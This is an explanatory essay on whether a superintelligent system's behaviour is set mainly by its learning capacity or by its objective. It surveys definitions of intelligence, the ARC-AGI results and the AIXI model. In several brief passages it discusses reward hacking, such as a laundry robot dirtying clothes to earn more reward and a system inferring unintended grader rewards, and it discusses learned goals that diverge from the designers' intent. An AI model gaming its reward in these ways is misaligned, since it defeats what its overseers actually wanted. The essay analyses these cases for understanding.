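# Learning capacity or objective: what determines what a superintelligent system does

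## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligent system usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. People disagree about how to predict what such a system would do. Some focus on how well it learns and what its users ask of it. Others focus on the objective its designers gave it, which they expect to matter more as the system gets better at learning. Rules about use deserve most of the attention if the system's uses determine the outcome. But if the objective determines it, the designers have settled much of the outcome before anyone uses the system.

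The word "intelligence" is ambiguous. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions, some of which describe a capacity to learn and others success in achieving goals. "Superintelligence" is ambiguous in the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, defines it by performance. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, prefers a definition based on learning. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he agreed with the host's summary that superintelligence is a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than a finished mind that already knows how.

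### Two claims

The capacity claim is that engineers who optimise a system for learning in general have not built it for any one task, so people can use it for whatever they like. On this view, what the system does depends on how well it learns and what people use it for. Sutskever describes such a system as a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little and whom people can send off to become a programmer or a doctor.

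The engineer Eric Drexler puts the claim most bluntly in the essay *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*. He treats intelligence as a resource for solving problems and says the question to ask is "what we should do with AI". One of his reasons is practical. Developers can copy a model millions of times, retrain it on filtered data and combine it with other models, and Drexler sees no single creature with plans of its own in any of this. *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, adds a reason based on training. Training keeps whichever internal settings do well on the tasks that developers care about. Unlike the evolution of animals, it does not select for the system's own survival. By default, then, a capable system should respond to the tasks people give it and have no drive to do anything else.

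The objective claim starts from the idea that a system's skill at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals it pursues. Two systems of equal capacity with different objectives will do different things, and the better they learn, the more their behaviour can differ, because a better learner finds more ways to raise its score, including ways the designers never imagined. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) argues that most definitions of "artificial general intelligence" describe capability and leave the system's goals open. Extra optimisation under a fixed objective does not give the system authority to question that objective.

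In the old legend, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and it did. His wish was granted exactly as he made it, so a greater power to grant wishes would not have helped him. BBC Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* pairs the legend with a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they truly want.

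A conceptual argument supports the same side. *Subjective functions* (2025) distinguishes learning from other kinds of change because learning improves performance, as measured by an objective function, a rule that assigns scores. If that is right, nobody can build a system to learn without giving it an objective, because improvement has to be measured against something. The capacity claim can accommodate this argument, but only by specifying that a general learner's objective must be so broad that it favours no particular use.

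The claims conflict less than their slogans suggest. Someone who tells Sutskever's student to become a doctor is giving it an objective, so a person who holds the objective claim can agree that uses matter. The remaining dispute is over whether the user's instruction replaces the aims left by training, and whether its words capture what the user wants. Drexler accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, but he attributes the dangerous cases to particular conditions and design choices, which developers can change. *Architectural Wisdom* is less hopeful and predicts that a bad objective will do the most damage at the superintelligent level. Sutskever holds some of both views. In the same interview, he imagined a sufficiently powerful system pursuing a sensible aim, such as caring for sentient life, very single-mindedly, and added that "we might not like the results".

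### Learning capacity and competence

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate two properties. People call a child intelligent for learning well, and an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. A six-year-old who picks up the rules of chess in ten minutes may still lose every game. The child has learning capacity, which is how well a person or system acquires new knowledge and skill, across how many kinds of task and from how little experience. The expert has competence, which is what a person or system can do now, whether or not it is still learning. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) finds a similar distinction in education, where people tend to call fast learners "gifted" but not "walking encyclopedias".

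The ability to learn and the ability to solve problems are easy to confuse because people nearly always have both. Drexler distinguishes them with the example of an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. The expert might still solve hard problems brilliantly, and we would still call them intelligent. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities when they run a learning procedure, stop it, and release the result as fixed software. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes the extreme case of a language model with frozen parameters and no randomness, which still answers some class of problems correctly but cannot learn. Genewein and colleagues rely on the same distinction when they warn against comparing an ideal learning algorithm with a finished model rather than with the model's architecture and training procedure.

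*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that advanced AI should be defined by its ability to learn, partly because this can be measured by how fast a system adapts to a new task. Defining it by competence would require an ever-growing list of benchmarks. The paper also denies that any learner can be good at everything, because a system that spreads finite energy over endless tasks will lose to one that concentrates on a few. So the capacity claim, that such a system can learn to do anything, is easiest to defend if "anything" means "anything important to people".

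Drexler drew the distinction for the sake of control. If acting always involved learning, every capable system would keep changing, and its makers might lose track of what it had become. A release that has stopped learning stays as it was when they tested it. This somewhat supports the capacity claim, though a frozen system also keeps whatever tendencies training gave it. In Drexler's own example of reinforcement learning, rewards shape behaviour only during training, but the behaviour remains afterwards. Developers can also choose not to freeze a system, and Sutskever expects deployment itself to include a period of learning by trial and error.

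### How a system comes by a goal

Programmers seldom write a goal directly into a modern AI system. They write a scoring rule, and a training procedure adjusts the system to score higher. In reinforcement learning, the system starts with parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, that produce fairly poor behaviour. It tries something, the scoring rule returns a number, and the procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Language models are first scored on how well they predict text, and that score shapes their behaviour too. If a system ends up with anything that deserves to be called a goal, this training produced it. For language models, *The Resource Frame* points to the training text as a source of goals, because the text is full of people who pursue power, make long plans and want to go on living, and models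 learn those patterns along with the grammar.

The objective the designers wrote down and the one the system came to pursue therefore need separate names. Experimenters have studied the difference between them closely since 2022. A call centre provides an everyday example of each.

| Term | Meaning | In the call centre |
|---|---|---|
| Specified objective | What the designers write down for the system to achieve, such as a grading rule or an instruction | The manager's rule: close as many calls as possible |
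| Reward | A number that scores behaviour and that reinforcement learning trains the system to increase | One bonus point for each closed call |
| Learned goal | What the trained system in fact pursues | An employee now aims to get callers off the line |
| Policy | The rule by which a system chooses an action, given what it has observed | "If the caller mentions a refund, transfer the call" |
| Use | The task to which people put the system after they have built it | The company moves the employee to telephone sales |
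| Final goal | Something a person or system pursues for its own sake | The employee wants to spend time with family |
| Instrumental goal | Something a person or system pursues because it helps to reach another goal | The employee wants to keep the job, for the wages |

The manager presumably wanted satisfied callers but recorded the number of closed calls because that was easy to count. The employee's habit developed in response to that count, and whether the employee will keep it after moving to sales is an open question. The two claims about AI disagree on the same question of whether a system put to a new use takes on a new goal or keeps its old one.

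### A sorting robot

Suppose a robot that sorts glass jars knows only method B, which sorts 7 jars per run and breaks none. Another robot, a better learner, has also discovered method A, which sorts 10 jars per run and breaks 4 of them. The owners can choose between two objectives. One counts the jars sorted, and the other subtracts 2 from that count for each jar broken.

| Method | Items sorted | Items broken | Score on the plain count | Score with the breakage penalty |
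|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 − (2 × 4) = 2 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The weak learner uses method B under either objective, because it has found no other method. The strong learner uses A under the plain count and B under the count with the penalty. Let *M* be the set of methods a robot has found, and let *R*(*m*) be the score that the objective assigns to method *m*. The robot uses the method in *M* with the highest score. In this example, learning capacity enlarges *M*, and the objective determines which method in *M* the robot uses. If *M* contains only one method, the robot uses it under any objective.

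An owner who has only watched the weak robot cannot tell which of the two objectives it has. The plain count looks harmless until a better learner pursues it. Adding a penalty for breakages does not fix this if the penalty is too small. With a penalty of *p* for each broken jar, method A scores 10 − 4*p*, which beats 7 whenever *p* is below 0.75. An owner who subtracts half a point per broken jar still gets broken glass, because method A then scores 8.

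But adding one more method can reverse the example's result. If an even better learner found method C, which sorts 12 items and breaks none, C would win under both objectives. The extra capacity would remove the harm, and the choice between these objectives would no longer matter. Whether more capacity makes the objective more important depends on which methods there are to find, and we can't learn that from invented numbers. The example also assumes that the robot pursues exactly the objective its owners wrote down, but a trained robot might have learned some other goal, such as keeping the belt moving. We need evidence to know how far the example applies to real systems.

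### What a system could do, what it tends to do, and what happens

Arguments about superintelligence often confuse three questions that can be separated in the robot example. The first is what the system could do. The strong learner could use A or B. The second is what it tends to do, which depends on its objective. The third is what then happens in the world, which also depends on the jars, the conveyor belt and anyone close enough to switch the robot off.

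In AI testing, a system's capabilities are what it could do, and its propensities are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that testing has concentrated on capabilities, even though risk comes from sufficient ability combined with certain tendencies. In the standard statistical model, success becomes more likely as ability rises above the difficulty of the task, so more ability is never a drawback. A tendency, however, can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, a proofreader with no caution misses errors, and one with too much raises needless queries. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the earlier work, therefore scores a model's responses against an interval with a lower and an upper bound.

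The researchers tested whether tendencies add anything to a prediction once the abilities are known. They trained a classifier to predict success on questions from the SAT, the LSAT and several other sources, using 18 ratings of what each question demands. A similar classifier that also had estimates of the models' propensities made better predictions. The researchers had developed rubrics for four propensities, which were a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. These traits are very different from a final goal. The result supports distinguishing what a system could do from what it tends to do, but it leaves open which would matter more in a far more capable system.

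Testers can move a model along the scale for a trait, from −3 to +3, by changing the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's text. So at least some of what a system tends to do is up to the people who deploy it, which gives the capacity claim some support as well.

A system's results also depend on the world it acts in. Genewein and colleagues write that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physical and computational limits bind any system. Asked whether putting fast learners to work across the economy would set off an intelligence explosion, Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely but found its pace hard to predict, partly because the world is very big and much of it moves at a different speed. In the robot example, the conveyor belt alone can limit the result. If it delivers only 7 jars in a run, method A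 can sort no more than 7 and loses its advantage over method B on the plain count.

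## Definitions of intelligence as learning and as success, from 1921

In 1921 the psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". This definition describes the ability to learn and leaves out any purpose for learning. People who start from it tend to find the capacity claim natural, because they see a very intelligent system as a very good learner and treat what it does with its learning as a separate matter. A definition based on achieving goals already includes an objective. Part of the dispute about superintelligence therefore depends on which definition each side starts from.

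### The psychologists' definitions

Several other early definitions resemble Woodrow's. W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience". S. S. Colvin wrote that people are intelligent insofar as they have learned, or can learn, to adjust to their environment. V. A. C. Henmon, also in 1921, defined it as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", which includes both learning capacity and competence. All of these appear in Legg and Hutter's 2007 collection.

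Psychologists disagreed about whether a person's aims belong in the definition of intelligence. Cyril Burt called intelligence "intellectual and not emotional or moral" and said that testers try to rule out the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry. Robert Sternberg defined what he called successful intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, whether that is good grades or a career in basketball, so a person's own aims set the standard for measuring it.

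AI researchers mostly agreed with Sternberg. Ten of the collection's eighteen definitions from AI researchers mention goals or ends, compared with four of the thirty-five from psychologists. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". But Roger Schank wrote that intelligence means "getting better over time", and Peter Voss described it as the ability to learn anything.

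One reason for the difference may be that engineers want to measure things, and Woodrow's definition is hard to turn into a measurement. Suppose one student learns chess in a month and another learns to read music in a month. To say which acquired more capacity, someone has to decide how much each skill is worth.

### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter combined the common features of the collected definitions into a single statement, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) then turned the statement into a formula.

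They first explain why a capacity for knowledge is not enough, using Henmon's definition as their example. They ask whether a library is intelligent, since it contains a lot of knowledge. They require that a system can use its knowledge effectively for some purpose. They suggest that information nobody can put to a number of uses is merely "data".

Woodrow's definition raised a different problem for Legg and Hutter about whether a young child, who learns quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They treated this as a question of time, reasoning that solving a hard problem immediately takes experience, while solving it eventually may take very little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might work. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows. Their definition therefore includes learning, but as a means to success.

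Legg and Hutter also gave a reason for including a goal in their definition. They argued that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be "unobservable" and have no practical consequences. This argument is about what an observer can detect. It doesn't show that a mind without an objective is impossible, and they don't claim it does.

The agent then has to find out what its goal is. A built-in goal would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude agents without language. Legg and Hutter used the same method as animal trainers and gave the agent a reward that indicates how good its current situation is. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment determines what earns it. Similarly, a dog in training always wants treats, and the trainer decides which trick earns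 them.

The formula for the intelligence of an agent is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*

- *π* (pi) is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action after everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* (mu) is an environment. It gives the probability of each observation and reward after each of the agent's actions.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay more than 1 in total reward.
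- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the policy can expect to earn in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

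A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a long random string has high complexity because no short program can print it. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

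Suppose there are only two environments, both games with two buttons, one of which lights up each round. The first game rewards pressing the lit button, and the second rewards pressing the dark one. Their complexities are 3 and 4 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/16. One policy always presses the lit button. The other tries both buttons for a while and then sticks with whatever was rewarded, and it loses a tenth of the available reward by doing so.

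| Policy | Expected reward, lit button pays (weight 1/8) | Expected reward, dark button pays (weight 1/16) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the lit button | 1 | 0 | 0.125 + 0 = 0.125 |
| Try both, then repeat what paid | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1125 + 0.05625 ≈ 0.169 |

The learner scores higher, even though the fixed policy plays the first game perfectly. But if the second game had a complexity of 7 bits, its weight would fall to 1/128, and the learner would score about 0.120, below the fixed policy's 0.125. The complexities depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, and later work found that the choice of language can change an agent's score a great deal.

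The two games differ only in what they reward. The reward is therefore part of each environment in the formula, and the learner scores well because it pursues whatever the environment rewards. A third player who understands both games perfectly but refuses to press anything would score 0. Woodrow could still call that player highly intelligent, but Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't distinguish the player from one who understands nothing.

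*On the universal definition of intelligence* points out that someone who plays a puzzle game for fun may give up points for enjoyment, while an AI probably aims only for a high score. Their scores then reflect their motives as well as their abilities. The paper also raises the problem of agents that succeed too literally. A laundry robot rewarded for washing dirty clothes might dirty clean ones so that it can wash them again. It would earn more reward and so count as more successful, but few people would call this intelligent.

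Even whether an agent should learn now or collect reward now depends on its objective. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 points per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads by about 936 to 900. Which is better depends on how much we value early reward, and Legg and Hutter let the environment determine that through the size and timing of its rewards.

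The formula fits some common judgements about machines. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it earns reward in one complicated environment and almost nowhere else. A simple program that records which actions earned reward after each observation would score higher. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition and leave practical tests to later work.

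### Efficiency in acquiring skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that Legg and Hutter's definition combines skill at particular tasks ("achieving goals") with adaptation ("in a wide range of environments"). He thought the field had paid too much attention to skill. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, since nobody is born knowing the game. A chess program may not have needed the ability to learn, because its developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

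Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. His definition distinguishes the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces to perform a task. If a procedure trains networks to play games, the procedure is the intelligent system, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program. Legg and Hutter would instead measure the intelligence of whichever agent was acting.

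His formula for one task, simplified a little, is:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet averages the result over all the tasks in the system's scope, meaning the tasks that matter and that the system can learn.

- Skill is the average score that the finished skill program gets on new examples of the task. In the main version of the formula, it is a fixed level that counts as solving the task.
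- Value is how much we care about reaching that skill on that task.
- Priors are what the system already knows about the solution before it starts to practise. Irrelevant knowledge barely counts.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during practice.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the simplest program that did perfectly in practice leaves unexplained, after allowing for what the system knew at the start.

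The full version also weights each course of practice by its probability, so a learner that reaches the required skill only half the time gets half the credit.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. In one of Chollet's examples, a system has to label points on a line as true or false, having seen that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The rule "true if above zero" fits both points, but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is true. A program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. That program is longer, and the extra information looks useless until the new point arrives.

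Chollet applies the same idea to children. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible would be badly prepared for later life. Much of the knowledge in a child's education brings no immediate reward. This somewhat supports the capacity claim, because a system trained narrowly for one reward may learn less of what it needs for other tasks.

In an invented example, three systems reach the same skill at a card game, and value and skill are both 1. The fast learner needs 10 hands of practice, the slow one needs 100, and the third starts with most of the strategy built in.

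| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 ÷ 2.0 = 0.3 |
| Mostly built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 1.0 = 0.1 |

All three play equally well by the end. The fast learner scores highest because it needed less help to reach that level. If it went through the other 90 hands after learning everything it needed, its experience would stay at 0.4, because they would contain nothing new for it. The slow learner's figure can exceed 1 because the same information counts again each time it fails to absorb it. The third learner scores poorly because it had little left to learn.

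The objective in this calculation comes from outside the learner. Each task has a scoring function that defines a good move, and whoever makes the comparison chooses the tasks, their values and the level of skill required. If the evaluators decide that card games don't matter and set their value to 0, all three learners contribute 0, although the learners themselves haven't changed. Chollet calls the values a subjective frame of reference and thinks a test of general intelligence should use tasks that matter to people, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for every possible machine. In his model, the learner tries to produce skilled programs, but he adds that "we do not attempt to model why" it should pursue that goal.

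*On the universal definition of intelligence* praises the shift from results to the process of learning, which it traces back to Woodrow, but raises two objections. First, children learn faster than adults in many studies, so by this definition intelligence would decline as people grow up. Second, learning curves can cross, as when a student who starts quickly slows down near mastery and is overtaken by one who started slowly. Chollet's fixed skill level answers the second objection, since the more efficient student is the one who reaches the chosen level with less experience. But a low level may favour one student and a high level the other, so the choice of level can decide who is more intelligent. The paper also takes the definition to assume unlimited data, which seems wrong, because Chollet's formula divides by the experience a system uses.

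A more serious problem with the mathematics is that generalisation difficulty depends heavily on the programming language used to measure program length, as *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows. In Gurevich's example, the two lengths in the ratio are 1 and 100, which gives a difficulty of 1/100. Another language might add 1,000,000 to both lengths. The ratio would then be 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, and the same easy task would be rated about as hard as a task can be. There is also no general way to compute these lengths. Gurevich doesn't think the formalism matters much to Chollet's approach, and Chollet wanted a useful guide for research rather than the only correct definition. In practice, the definition has had its influence through a set of puzzles.

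### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his definition in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to hold priors constant by relying only on knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as the idea that objects persist, and he limited experience by giving few examples. The score is the fraction of puzzles solved, so the test applies Chollet's definition without calculating his formula.

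The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through huge numbers of small programs. The best score in the 2024 competition was 53.5%. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, and that year's winning team reached 24%. The *Results* table kept by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second in November 2026.

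Some of that improvement may come from priors. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the third version, describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The report treats this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. In either case, a high score would overstate how efficiently the model learns.

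The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a handful of actions. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one game in which small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. The player has to discover this by trial and error. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial.

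So a system has to find out the goal for itself. The technical report lists goal-setting among the four abilities it tests and describes it as deciding what to aim for from "intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But the designers have already decided what counts as winning, and the game shows the player its progress through the levels, so the system discovers a goal rather than choosing one. The test also presupposes that the system will try to finish levels.

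The test also measures both learning what the task is and solving it. Legg and Hutter noted that this happens when testers use rewards to guide an animal, so the results need careful interpretation. They still used rewards in their own measure because it had to apply to every kind of machine. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately measures both. Its score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also new to the game, and some of those actions go into working out what the game is about.

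Scores rose quickly. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, and the technical report described highly efficient adaptation as still well out of reach for machines. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. The November results table shows GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

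ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

The same model did much worse with less memory. In the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, its best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. The test therefore measures the learning capacity of a model together with the software around it, and developers can change that software without retraining the model.

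These results make the capacity claim more concrete, because some systems now learn certain unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people do. They don't show what such a system would do when nobody has decided what counts as winning. The ability to infer an unstated goal from sparse feedback would help a system work out what a user who gives vague instructions wants, but also what its grader rewards, including behaviour its designers never meant to reward.

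### What each definition assumes about goals

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and their goals are closed-ended. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Someone who defines AGI as beating people at a broad set of tasks could conclude that the same systems are AGI.

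*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) studied this kind of disagreement. It used several definitions to check the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance, not under those based on learning efficiency or a full profile of human mental abilities. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%, so the verdict on learning efficiency is out of date. The general point still holds, because better scores can't settle which definition people should use.

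One of the paper's criteria is whether a definition makes clear if a general intelligence must set its own goals. Definitions based on outperforming people at tasks get a low mark because they don't address the question. Chollet's definition gets a middle mark. Aguilera Briones sees in it an "indifference to autonomous goal-setting" that follows from treating intelligence as efficiency, but finds no explicit statement that carrying out prompted tasks is enough. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework gets a high mark because it grades autonomy on a separate scale.

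Chollet's definition doesn't depend on a system's goals. This suits the capacity claim, since we can call a system highly intelligent without supposing that it wants anything. But a system with strong goals of its own could get the same score as a system with none, provided that it cooperated during the test.

Definitions of intelligence that don't include a goal have trouble explaining why an intelligent system would act. *On the universal definition of intelligence* discusses the theory that intelligence is the ability to predict. If you are walking to school and predict that you will be late, the prediction alone gives you no reason to run. Under this theory, a weather-forecasting system would also count as intelligent. The paper's own proposal adds the ability to benefit from predictions, which again raises the question of what counts as a benefit.

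The definition of intelligence therefore affects whether a superintelligence can exist without an objective. It cannot under Legg and Hutter's measure, because an agent that ignored reward would score badly however well it understood the world. Under Chollet's definition, each task has its own scoring rule, so one learner can serve many objectives in turn. Woodrow's definition and Sutskever's idea of a mind that can learn to do every job don't settle whether a superintelligence needs an objective.

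We need a scoring rule to measure learning, but that doesn't prove that the learner has a goal. Engineers can time a car around a track even though the car has no goal. A learning system is a harder case, because developers often use the score to train it as well as to test it.

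## An ideal general learner under different rewards and priors, from 2000

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, the ideal learner with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, in 2000. It is a good test case for the dispute because it has unlimited computing power and no built-in specialism. Its behaviour depends on its reward, as the objective claim predicts, but also on its prior, which neither claim covers. The prior is the set of weights the learner gives to possible worlds before it sees any evidence.

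### How AIXI learns and chooses

AIXI starts with a list of every environment that a computer program can describe. As Genewein and colleagues explain, each environment has its own reward rule, so AIXI is uncertain at first about both how the world works and what earns reward. It takes its starting weights from the Legg-Hutter formula, where each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. AIXI then repeats three steps.

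1. It takes an action and receives an observation and a reward.
2. It multiplies each environment's weight by the probability which that environment gave to what just happened, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. If an environment had ruled the event out, its weight falls to zero. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the learning as the elimination of programs that contradict the history so far.
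3. It works out how much reward every possible policy can expect from here on, and takes the next action of the best one.

The calculation in the third step has the same form as the Legg-Hutter formula, but uses the updated weights:

expected reward of *π* = Σ *w*(*ν*) × *V*(*π*, *ν*), added up over every environment *ν*

Here *w*(*ν*) is the current weight of the environment *ν* (nu), and *V* counts only future reward. Someone also has to decide how far ahead to count reward and how quickly its value falls the later it arrives.

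AIXI is optimal on average, meaning that no agent has a higher expected reward across all environments, weighted by the prior. Genewein and colleagues point out that another agent may still get more reward in a particular environment, as a lucky gambler may beat a careful one.

### The same learner with a different reward

Suppose a robot looks after a potted plant and doesn't know whether it is a fern or a cactus. The fern world has a complexity of 2 bits and the cactus world 3 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, and the robot starts out two-thirds sure it has a fern. Then a neighbour waters the plant, and it droops. Water makes a fern droop one time in five and a cactus four times in five. The new weights are 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.05 for the fern and 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.1 for the cactus, so the robot is now two-thirds sure it has a cactus.

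The robot can water the plant or leave it dry for the rest of the month. A fern survives with probability 0.9 if the robot waters it and 0.1 if it doesn't. A cactus survives with probability 0.2 if the robot waters it and 0.9 if it doesn't. One owner gives the robot a reward of 1 if the plant survives. Another owner wants the pot for something else and gives the robot a reward of 1 if the plant dies.

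| Reward | Evidence | Expected reward for watering | Expected reward for leaving it dry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant lives | Before it droops | 0.67 | 0.37 | Water |
| Plant lives | After it droops | 0.43 | 0.63 | Leave dry |
| Plant dies | Before it droops | 0.33 | 0.63 | Leave dry |
| Plant dies | After it droops | 0.57 | 0.37 | Water |

Both robots form the same new beliefs when they see the drooping leaves, and switching actions in response raises each one's expected reward by 0.2. But they still do opposite things. If a third owner rewarded only saving water, the robot would leave the plant dry whatever it believed about plants.

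In Hutter's original model, the reward is part of the environment, so AIXI would have to learn which owner it was working for. This is quite close to the claim that learning capacity determines what a system does, because the same general learner would serve whoever controlled its rewards.

The objective can also be built into the agent. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a value to each complete history of actions and observations. One of Wyeth and Hutter's reasons is that people who want safe AI may want a goal they can specify and swap. Their general form also covers agents that seek knowledge instead of reward.

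A best policy provably exists for any continuous utility function, roughly one where events in the very distant future make very little difference. Some goals fail this condition. For example, "press the button, but as late as you can" has no best policy, because waiting one more day is always better than pressing today.

Changing the goal also raises the question of how to treat programs on AIXI's list that stop producing output, which the usual sum of rewards hides. One interpretation treats this as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 per round. The risky action gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, while always choosing the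 risky one is worth only 2/3.

In this calculation, death has a value of zero. Adding more than 1/3 to the utility of a history that ends would reverse the ranking of those two policies without changing the agent's beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter also mention earlier work on agents whose rewards are all negative. Such agents behave suicidally because zero is better than the negative rewards they would get by staying alive.

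### Why the prior depends on a choice of language

AIXI's prior uses the same complexities as the Legg-Hutter formula, so it also depends on the choice of programming language. The language is that of a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can imitate any other. For almost any strange world, one can design a reference machine on which that world has a very short program.

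Hutter did not expect this to matter much. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his exposition of the model, aims for an unbiased learner that can learn any learnable task. It mentions only in passing that the prior "(slightly)" depends on the machine. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* contrasts AIXI with ordinary Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open, and calls AIXI "completely and essentially uniquely defined".

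For pure prediction, this confidence is justified. Changing the machine changes the total number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence by at most a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short sequence, one can always choose a machine that predicts any desired continuation. But as the sequence grows, the predictions stop depending on the machine. The treatise also suggests first giving the learner a lot of existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, so that every new sequence is in effect a long one.

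Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such guarantee carries over to AIXI. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether a forecast was right, whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the consequences of what it does. Its mistaken beliefs about the other options can therefore last forever, just as a traveller who turns left at every fork never finds out what was on the right.

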